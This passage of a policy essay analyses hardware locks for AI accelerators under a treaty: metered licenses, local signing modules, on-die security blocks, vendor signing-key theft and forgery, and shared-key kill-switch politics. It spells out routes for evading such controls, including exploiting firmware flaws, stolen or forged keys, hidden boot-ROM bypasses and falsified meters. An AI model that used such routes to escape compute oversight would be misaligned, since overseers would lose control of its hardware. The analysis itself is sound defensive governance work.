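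Researchers tested a Rowhammer attack on a workstation card, the RTX A6000, with error correction turned off, and none of their demonstrations altered GSP-RM. A later attack, GPUThor, worked on workstation cards with error correction on. Its developers found no bit flips in HBM, the type of memory used in data-center accelerators, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. But both attacks show that the contents of memory can change after a boot check has approved them.

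On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver package, 63 of them rated high. Some were in firmware and others in the kernel layer, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The possible consequences included an attacker running their own code.

NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, has had flaws that come closer to what a treaty-bound owner would want. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a critical flaw that let privileged users into protected areas of the chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the computer's system firmware that could let a privileged attacker run code. Flaws that require privileges are less dangerous to most customers, but the requirement would not hinder an owner who already has them. Neither notice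 concerns a data-center accelerator, although the debug flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025 was in the firmware of its Hopper systems.

When the treaty's parties learn of a flaw in firmware version 12, they can remove that version from the module's list. With a boot lock alone, the change has no effect on an accelerator until it restarts.

### A license that runs out

The remedy is to approve a limited amount of use instead of an unlimited session. Petrie's 2024 design does this with licenses, small files that a regulator signs. Each license contains one chip's ID number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the count closely tracks how long a chip has been in use.

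After secure boot, the accelerator's firmware does the following:

1. It looks for a license in local storage. The device identity must match the accelerator's own, the license number must be higher than any it has used before, and the allowance must be reasonable, so not negative, for example. It also checks the signature with the regulator's public key.
2. If it finds no valid license, it requests one and refuses to compute.
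3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down while the accelerator runs. At zero, it halts the accelerator and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

An owner could extend the license from 6.8 to 13.6 days by halving the clock speed, but the accelerator would do about the same total work. If the accelerator lost power after two days at full speed, the remaining 4.8 days would be lost because the design does not save the meter's reading.

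The record of used licenses would be safest in fuses, like a rollback counter. Five years of 6.8-day licenses would take about 270 entries. If the accelerator had 100 spare fuses and burned one per license, each license would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years, and every power cut would use up another fuse. A nonce avoids this because the accelerator only has to store its latest request.

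Petrie's design puts the regulator's public key in the firmware file, so the vendor could replace the key by signing new firmware. A boot lock would store the module's key in fuses instead.

Petrie roughly estimates that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Chip licensing already exists commercially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions. But Intel's customers are not states trying to defeat the mechanism.

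### Renewing licenses from the module

A distant regulator would need to issue licenses that last for days, but a module on the same board could renew them every few minutes. Suppose each license lasts an hour, which is 6.12 trillion cycles at 1.7 gigahertz. The module could issue it by adding an allowance to the message it signs at boot:

1. The accelerator boots with the module's approval and sets its meter to 6.12 trillion.
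2. When half the allowance is left, it generates a new nonce and sends it to the module with its identity and the firmware's hash.
3. The module confirms that its own authorization is current and that the firmware and the accelerator are still on its lists. It signs the request together with a new allowance.
4. The accelerator checks the signature, sets the meter back to 6.12 trillion and erases the nonce.

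If each renewal sets the meter back to a fixed value instead of adding to it, an owner can't build up months of allowance by renewing early. In Petrie's design, by contrast, an owner who had saved ten of the example licenses could keep running for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing them.

If the owner unplugs the module halfway through an hour-long license, the accelerator has 3.06 trillion cycles left, or 30 minutes. It sends a request, gets no valid reply, and halts when those cycles run out. Restarting the accelerator would only make it stop sooner, because it also needs the module to boot. If the module were unplugged halfway through Petrie's 6.8-day license, the accelerator would keep running for another 3.4 days.

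The module's own authorization can last longer than the licenses it issues. If the treaty's parties renewed it once a week, a data center could lose contact with them for several days and keep working. If the parties decided to stop the accelerators, the last one would halt within a week and an hour.

The same arrangement limits how long an owner can exploit a known flaw. If the parties can reach the module to remove version 12 from its list, accelerators running that version halt within an hour. Otherwise, the accelerators halt after the module's authorization expires.

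A flaw that the parties don't know about is harder to deal with. The module receives only the hash of the approved file, so it would keep renewing licenses for an accelerator whose restrictions the owner had secretly disabled. The parties would need inspections or some other way to discover the tampering.

### Moving the countdown into the circuits

An owner who can exploit a flaw in the firmware may also be able to stop the firmware from counting. Petrie (2024) considers attacks that falsify the meter, run work in a way that avoids the checks, or disable the halt. He suggests comparing several meters and canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree, and tying the checks to operations that happen often and are hard to turn off. These measures would make an attack harder, but the same firmware would still carry them out.

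In 2025, Petrie proposed moving enforcement into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator's die, because firmware checks have single points of failure that a skilled attacker could physically target. Each security block has its own random number generator, signature checker and meter, so defeating one does not unlock the others.

The allowance on a block's meter starts at zero whenever the power comes on and rises only when a valid license arrives. The block performs a small task that the accelerator needs, such as sending a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing this and the accelerator's computations fail.

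Petrie estimates that a compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and that a complete block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and would take up about the same share of the die.

To keep using the accelerator, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without disrupting the tasks they perform. The blocks could run their checks at different, random times so that a single voltage disturbance would not defeat them all. Designers would also have to confirm that no useful computation could run without using any of the blocks.

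Ten thousand copies of a block do not help if an attack works on every copy. A stolen signing key could unlock all the blocks that accept it, and a mistake in the signature checker would be in every copy. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches of accelerators and several kinds of block on each accelerator, including some that don't use cryptography.

The module would also have more work. With 16-byte nonces, 10,000 blocks would send it 160 kilobytes for each renewal. If it signed 100 messages a second, it would need 100 seconds to renew one accelerator and more than 13 minutes to renew eight. This delay is acceptable for daily renewals but awkward for hourly ones. Petrie notes that sending so much data to an outside authority could worry operators of isolated data centers, because someone might hide stolen information in it. A local module would reduce this concern,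 since the nonces could stay in the building.

The security blocks have been designed but not built. In April 2026, Ansari classed them as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also points out that blocks spread across a die have no single tamper-proof boundary. The flexHEG guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it is again a single point of failure. Ansari favors the enclosed processor for international verification.

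Security blocks could stop firmware from extending its own license. But a block has no information about what the accelerator is computing, so an owner could still exploit flawed firmware until the license expired.

### The cost of short licenses

With short licenses, a broken module can stop legitimate work. Suppose a company trains a model on 16,000 accelerators, with one module for every eight. If each of the 2,000 modules fails once in ten years on average, one will fail about every 44 hours. Large training runs usually need their accelerators to stay synchronized, so losing eight can hold up all the others.

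A longer license gives the company more time to replace a failed module, but it also lets an owner who unplugs the modules keep computing for longer. The table shows the case where accelerators renew their licenses when half the allowance is left and the owner unplugs the modules just after a renewal. The owner is assumed to have 10,000 accelerators, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training.

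| License lasts | Clock cycles at 1.7 GHz | Shortest time to replace a failed module | Operations the owner can still perform |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 6.1 × 10¹² | 30 minutes | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 12 hours | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 6.8 days | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 30-day license would let the owner train such a model after leaving the treaty, while a one-day license would allow only about a thirtieth of the computation needed. A license of about a day therefore seems a reasonable compromise for a fleet of this size, provided the data center keeps spare modules that the accelerators already recognize.

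An accelerator could also slow down instead of stopping when its license expires. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organization RAND in which performance would fall to 1% of normal. This might give a company time to save its work, and 10,000 slowed accelerators would do only as much as 100 normal ones. But a state with a million accelerators would still have the equivalent of 10,000.

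Losing the connection to the authority that issues licenses is a similar problem. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If the signing keys were lost, the accelerators could never run again, so Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places. But each copy gives a thief another chance to steal a key and issue unlimited licenses.

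## What can the holder of the vendor's signing key do?

Firmware has to stop the accelerator when a license runs out, but today's NVIDIA accelerators run any firmware that NVIDIA has signed, subject to rollback protection. Whoever holds the vendor's signing key can therefore sign firmware that never checks for a license from the module. Neither secure boot nor a rollback counter would stop that firmware, because its signature would be valid and the signer could choose its version number. Removing the check from secret firmware might take a skilled team months, but the modified firmware would work on every accelerator that accepts signatures made with the key.

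Malicious firmware could carry a valid vendor signature if a thief copied the key, an employee misused it, or a government ordered the vendor to sign. If the signature scheme is weak enough, an attacker can forge a signature without the key.

### Stolen keys

In February 2022, the extortion group LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA's network. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and published about 20 gigabytes. The published files included two certificates NVIDIA used to sign drivers and other programs, and criminals soon signed malware with them. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to TechPowerUp, but Windows still accepted them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to looser rules for certificates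 issued before July 29, 2015.

Windows accepts the stolen certificates as proof that a program comes from NVIDIA, but a GPU's security processor checks firmware against NVIDIA's firmware key rather than Windows' list of trusted certificates. No firmware key is known to have been among the leaked files. The theft shows that intruders could reach some of NVIDIA's signing material, though the company may guard its firmware keys much better.

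Attackers stole firmware keys from the computer maker MSI in a break-in in March 2023. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts firmware image signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. (An earlier Dark Reading report, *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, gave 116 products for the Boot Guard keys.) Boot Guard is Intel's feature for checking the first firmware a PC runs. The chipset's fuses hold a hash of the computer maker's public key, much as an accelerator's fuses would hold the hash of the module's key.

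Boot Guard depended on MSI keeping its private keys secret. Once they leaked, anyone could sign altered firmware for the affected products with almost no extra effort per machine. The leak is hard to repair because nobody can replace the public key's hash in the fuses. Binarly warns that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design.

In March 2025, a researcher told Binarly about another such leak, of Boot Guard private keys from the laptop maker Clevo. The keys were in a firmware update package that also contained user manuals, according to slides from a UEFI Forum (2025) conference.

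These leaks also raise the question of who created the keys. Intel's first statement, published by ServeTheHome (2023), referred to claims about MSI's own signing keys. But after an earlier leak, Binarly had found Intel and Supermicro devices that shared a Boot Guard key, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. If an accelerator's vendor generated the module's key, the vendor could keep a copy and supply both signatures itself. The treaty body would therefore have to generate the module's key on its own equipment.

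### Keys that insiders expose

Employees and suppliers can expose a key without any break-in. On most PCs, a Platform Key determines which other keys the computer trusts when it starts an operating system. American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for PC makers, supplied test keys labeled "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace them, but many did not. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found untrusted test keys in almost 850 devices, in firmware released between 2012 and 2024.

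One of the private keys became public when someone, allegedly an employee of a contract manufacturer, posted source code on GitHub, where it stayed for at least four months. A four-character password protected the file that contained the key. The key worked on both gaming laptops and server boards. In a follow-up, Binarly (2024) found that the leaked key was the most common test key in firmware that users submitted for checking. TechSpot reports that 791 submitted firmware files, about 8.5%, contained an untrusted key, and that some came from voting machines, cash machines and medical devices.

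The manufacturers wrongly assumed that someone else had replaced the test key. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends installing new firmware and points to a tool that replaces the Platform Key. This repair works because the key is in rewritable memory and most owners want it replaced. A test key's hash in an accelerator's fuses would be permanent, and the accelerator's owner might welcome it. Inspectors should therefore compare the hash in each accelerator's fuses with the hash of the treaty body's published key.

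The person who posted the AMI key seems to have been careless, not disloyal. A deliberate insider could do more damage and leave less evidence. Companies often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. An employee with access to the device can't copy the key but may be able to have it sign one unauthorized file. Requiring two employees to approve each signature helps prevent this, but not if management wants the file signed.

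### Orders from a government

A government could order a vendor to sign firmware that ignores the module. There seems to be no public case of this with an accelerator, but a US court issued a similar order in February 2016. It required Apple to create and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone and would work only on that phone. The FBI sought Apple's help because the phone would accept only software that Apple had signed. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request in March after getting into the phone another way. No appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

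For a treaty, a government forcing the vendor to sign firmware is worse than someone stealing the key, because the vendor's own engineers would write the firmware and could keep it secret. It would also favor one side, since if the vendor's signature were enough, the United States could have NVIDIA let accelerators in America run without their modules while those in China still needed them. China could do the same with Huawei. Each government would therefore have good reason to reject a lock that depended only on the other country's vendor.

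### Forged signatures

In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed that they could make AMD processors accept microcode that AMD had not signed. Microcode is a layer of replaceable code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's signature check hashed data with a function called AES-CMAC. This function is safe for that purpose only if its key is secret, but several generations of AMD processors used an example key from a NIST publication.

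The check was secure only if nobody could produce different data with the same hash. The researchers knew the key, so they could produce such data and forge approval without AMD's private key. In their demonstration, they made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. An accelerator with such a fault would send the module the same nonce at every boot.

The attack needed administrator access to the computer but no laboratory equipment, so an owner could use software to apply it to a whole fleet. The altered microcode was lost when the power went off and had to be reloaded. AMD fixed the check with an update, but a faulty check in an accelerator's boot ROM might be impossible to fix.

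### Which safeguards would help?

Five safeguards could limit what the holder of the vendor's signing key can do, but all of them fail if the vendor has built a hidden bypass of the signature check into the boot ROM.

| Safeguard | If someone steals the vendor's key | If a government compels the vendor after the chips are made | If the vendor rigged the boot ROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boot ROM also requires the module's signature | The module can refuse the thief's firmware | The module can refuse the vendor's firmware | Fails |
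| Several states must sign each release | The thief needs several keys | Other states can refuse | Fails |
| The boot ROM or the module accepts only releases in a public log | The release becomes visible | The release becomes visible | Fails |
| Each batch of chips has its own key | Limits the number of chips affected | No help | Fails |
| Revocation of the stolen key | Helps on chips where someone burns the fuse | No help, because the vendor signs with another key | Fails |

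Requiring firmware to carry both the vendor's and the module's signatures limits the holder of the vendor's signing key the most, provided that the treaty body itself draws up the module's list of approved releases. If the module automatically added every new vendor release to that list, its signature would provide no protection against the key holder.

The parties could also divide the power to sign among several states. Petrie and Aarne give code that makes a device accept an update if at least *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed it. The device computes the file's hash, checks each signature against that party's public key, ignores unknown signers, and counts each party at most once. A chip without this code can get similar protection from a threshold signature, in which several parties use shares of one private key to produce a single ordinary signature. But NVIDIA already has its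 current firmware keys in full and could not prove that it had destroyed every copy after splitting them.

A public log would list the hash of every signed release, so that inspectors could obtain and examine the files. Web browsers use similar logs to expose falsely issued certificates. But a vendor under a secret order would leave the release out of the log, so something has to check that a release is listed before the accelerator boots it. If the boot ROM already required the module's signature, the module could do this check without any change to the chip. For example, it might approve only releases that had been in the log for at least 30 days.

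Inspectors can't use a log of releases to prove that a vendor signed nothing else. Petrie and Aarne point out that showing a signature proves that it exists, but proving that no other signature exists would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. A gap in the numbers would then reveal a missing release, as long as no copy of the key existed elsewhere.

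Attestation could help inspectors find unlogged firmware that an owner had used. Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting the chip, and it keeps a cumulative record of the versions it has run since the last cold boot. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a device runs version A, then B, then C. An inspector who looked only at the first and current versions would miss B, but the cumulative record includes it until the next cold boot.

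Signing each batch of accelerators with a different key offers little protection if the batches are large. If a vendor used 20 keys for a million accelerators, one stolen key would still free 50,000 of them from control, more than enough for a large training run. Batches would have to be well below 10,000. The keys would also have to be stored in different places, because one break-in can expose many keys, as when a break-in at MSI exposed those for 166 products.

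Revocation helps even less, because an owner who has obtained a stolen key won't burn the fuse that retires it.

A hidden bypass in the boot ROM defeats every safeguard, because the ROM either checks the firmware's signature itself or decides whether to request a check from the module. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI companies against states, that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass all other security mechanisms. They recommend testing sample accelerators before acceptance, partly to confirm that the accelerators reject unsigned code. This would reveal a missing signature check, but not a secret second key, because a ROM that accepted one would still reject an ordinary test file. Inspectors would have to read the ROM's code from finished chips to find such a key.

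However, a vendor can't change the ROM in a chip it has already made. If the vendor built the ROM honestly to require both signatures, a government that pressures it in 2030 can't get that requirement removed from chips made in 2028. But on AMD's server processors, the code that checks the second signature is in a replaceable bootloader, so a government could still compel AMD to remove the check later.

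### How long will the signatures stay secure?

A signature scheme fixed in ROM has to withstand every attack discovered during the chip's life. Suppose a vendor finishes an accelerator's ROM in 2027 and sells the chip until 2030, and customers use it until 2035. An attack published in 2033 would let owners forge approval for chips still running. The vendor could put a stronger check in new firmware, but the old ROM would still accept forged firmware that lacked that check.

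NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use RSA signatures with 3,072-bit keys, according to the Linux kernel documentation. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product can compute the private key and sign anything.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, rose to 896 bits in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on September 19. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on GPUs. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of GPUs.

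NVIDIA's keys are still far beyond this record. For the best published method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 3,072-bit number about 10¹⁷ times as much. If the available computing power grew tenfold every year, closing the 10¹⁷-fold gap would take 17 years.

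The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that Caliptra uses as its conventional scheme. In 2019, two researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. One of them, Google's Craig Gidney, cut the estimate to under one million in 2025. No machine of that size existed then. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, not better hardware, so chip designers can't judge how long a key will stay secure from hardware progress alone.

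An attacker would also have to forge Caliptra's second, post-quantum signature, for which chip makers can choose between two schemes, LMS and ML-DSA-87.

LMS relies only on the strength of a hash function, which makes it a cautious choice, but each key can sign only a limited number of messages. Caliptra's version allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768. CHIPS Alliance allows the vendor 32 such keys, enough for about a million firmware releases, and the owner one.

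That limit is high enough for signing releases but too low for a module that signs every renewal. A module that renewed eight accelerators' licenses every 30 minutes would sign 384 messages a day and use up an LMS key in 85 days. ML-DSA-87 has no such limit, and its 4,627-byte signatures are short enough to send at every renewal.

Backing up an LMS key is also risky. Each signature uses up one part of the key, and using the same part twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A restored backup might not record which parts were already used. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys in several hardware security modules in different places, so a vendor that lost one key could switch to another.

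Post-quantum schemes have had less scrutiny than RSA, so Petrie suggests hedging with some security blocks that use no cryptography. In one design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensing authority. The block randomly picks 50 of them, and a valid license must supply their values. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Those 25 bits have about 34 million possible combinations, which would take roughly a year to try at one per second. But the authority has to store each block's secret bits, and a thief who copied its records could issue licenses for every block.

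### Who keeps the module's keys?

The treaty body's own keys can also leak or be lost. The treaty body could limit the damage by keeping a root key offline and giving each module a separate key. The accelerator's fuses would hold a hash of the root public key. The treaty body would use the root key to sign a certificate for each module, listing the module's public key and the accelerators it served. The boot ROM would check that certificate before accepting the module's reply.

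An owner who extracted the key from a module that served eight accelerators could free only those eight. If a module broke, the treaty body could issue a certificate for a replacement without changing any fuses. But anyone who stole the root key could free every accelerator. If the treaty body lost the root key, it could never authorize another module.

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use such a key. This also reduces the danger of losing it, as long as the rule does not require everyone. Suppose that, over the life of a treaty, each of five states has a 10% chance of letting a thief copy its key and a 5% chance of losing the key for good. If these events are independent, the results are:

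| Signatures required | States that can block a decision together | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can ever sign again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One key, held by one state | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 23% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other values. Requiring all five signatures protects best against theft and worst against loss. The events might not be independent, because a flaw in one brand of hardware security module could expose several states' keys at once. The states should therefore buy their modules from different makers.

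Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys the keys to disable the chips permanently. If the attacker's and its rival's accelerators depended on the same keys, destroying the keys would hurt the attacker too, unless it had already found a way to bypass the locks on its own chips.

### Is the module a kill switch?

A state that can refuse to renew a rival's licenses can shut down the rival's accelerators. China has already raised this concern about ordinary NVIDIA chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

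NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, published on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that the company should not add them either, because any built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that had built-in access for the US government and was found by researchers to have flaws. He also rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because a phone's owner chooses that feature and can turn it off.

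Part of Reber's argument applies to a treaty module, because an owner could not turn the lock off, and a thief with the root key could threaten to disable a whole fleet or sell permission to run it. But Reber mainly objects to secret access and to control by one party. States would openly negotiate a treaty module, inspect its design and share its keys.

A vendor can't use its signing key alone as a kill switch. NVIDIA can sign new firmware, but it can't make the owner of an offline H20 install it, and the existing firmware will keep running. By contrast, an accelerator that needs a module to keep renewing its approval will stop if the module doesn't renew it. China's concern about a kill switch would therefore be more justified for a treaty module than it was for the H20.

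As introduced in May 2025, the US Chip Security Act would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill would not require a remote shutdown mechanism, but it would have the Commerce Department study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. A foreign buyer could reasonably see that study as a first step toward a kill switch.

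Aarne and Petrie propose shared control to protect against abuse. Under their basic scheme, all the approving states must sign each firmware update, and each update expires after a set period. If the states can't agree on the next update, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one, so no single state can shut down the accelerators by refusing to sign. For separate operating licenses, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so the accelerators would stop only if all of those states refused.

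A state that could sign its own licenses could leave the treaty and keep its accelerators running. With only two rivals, if either side's signature is enough, each can renew its own licenses. The only alternative is to require both signatures, which lets each side shut down the other's accelerators by refusing to sign.

Giving a third party a signature can keep both the owner and its rival from deciding renewal alone. Suppose renewal requires *k* of *n* signatures, the owner's bloc controls *a* of them, and the rival's bloc controls *b*. The owner's bloc can't renew alone if *a* < *k*, and the rival's bloc can't block renewal alone if *b* ≤ *n* − *k*. Both conditions can hold only if *a* + *b* < *n*, so someone outside both blocs must control at least one signature. For example, if each bloc controls two signatures, a neutral state controls one, and renewal requires three, the neutral state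 decides any dispute between the blocs. It would not have to inspect anyone's data center, so the rivals might accept it more readily than a neutral inspector, but both would have reason to put pressure on it.

Letting a majority extend an update creates another opportunity to cheat. Aarne and Petrie describe how states could publicly agree to stricter firmware and then secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of their own data centers. The accelerators there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to hold everyone's accelerators hostage by refusing to sign.

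A guaranteed minimum of computing would make shutdown less threatening. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small clusters with slow network connections could always be allowed to run any computation. For a boot lock, the minimum might be a restricted firmware version that the accelerator could start without the module. The guarantee only helps if it is irrevocable, so the parties couldn't withdraw that version even if it had a security flaw. An owner could then exploit the flaw on every accelerator indefinitely.

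Shared control also depends on the locks working equally well on both sides. Aarne and Petrie warn that one state might secretly unlock its own accelerators and then refuse to approve updates for everyone else's, so that its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running. They think that even the possibility of this could lead major states to reject binding rules and rely on verification alone, because a state whose chips have no lock can respond as soon as it catches the other side cheating.
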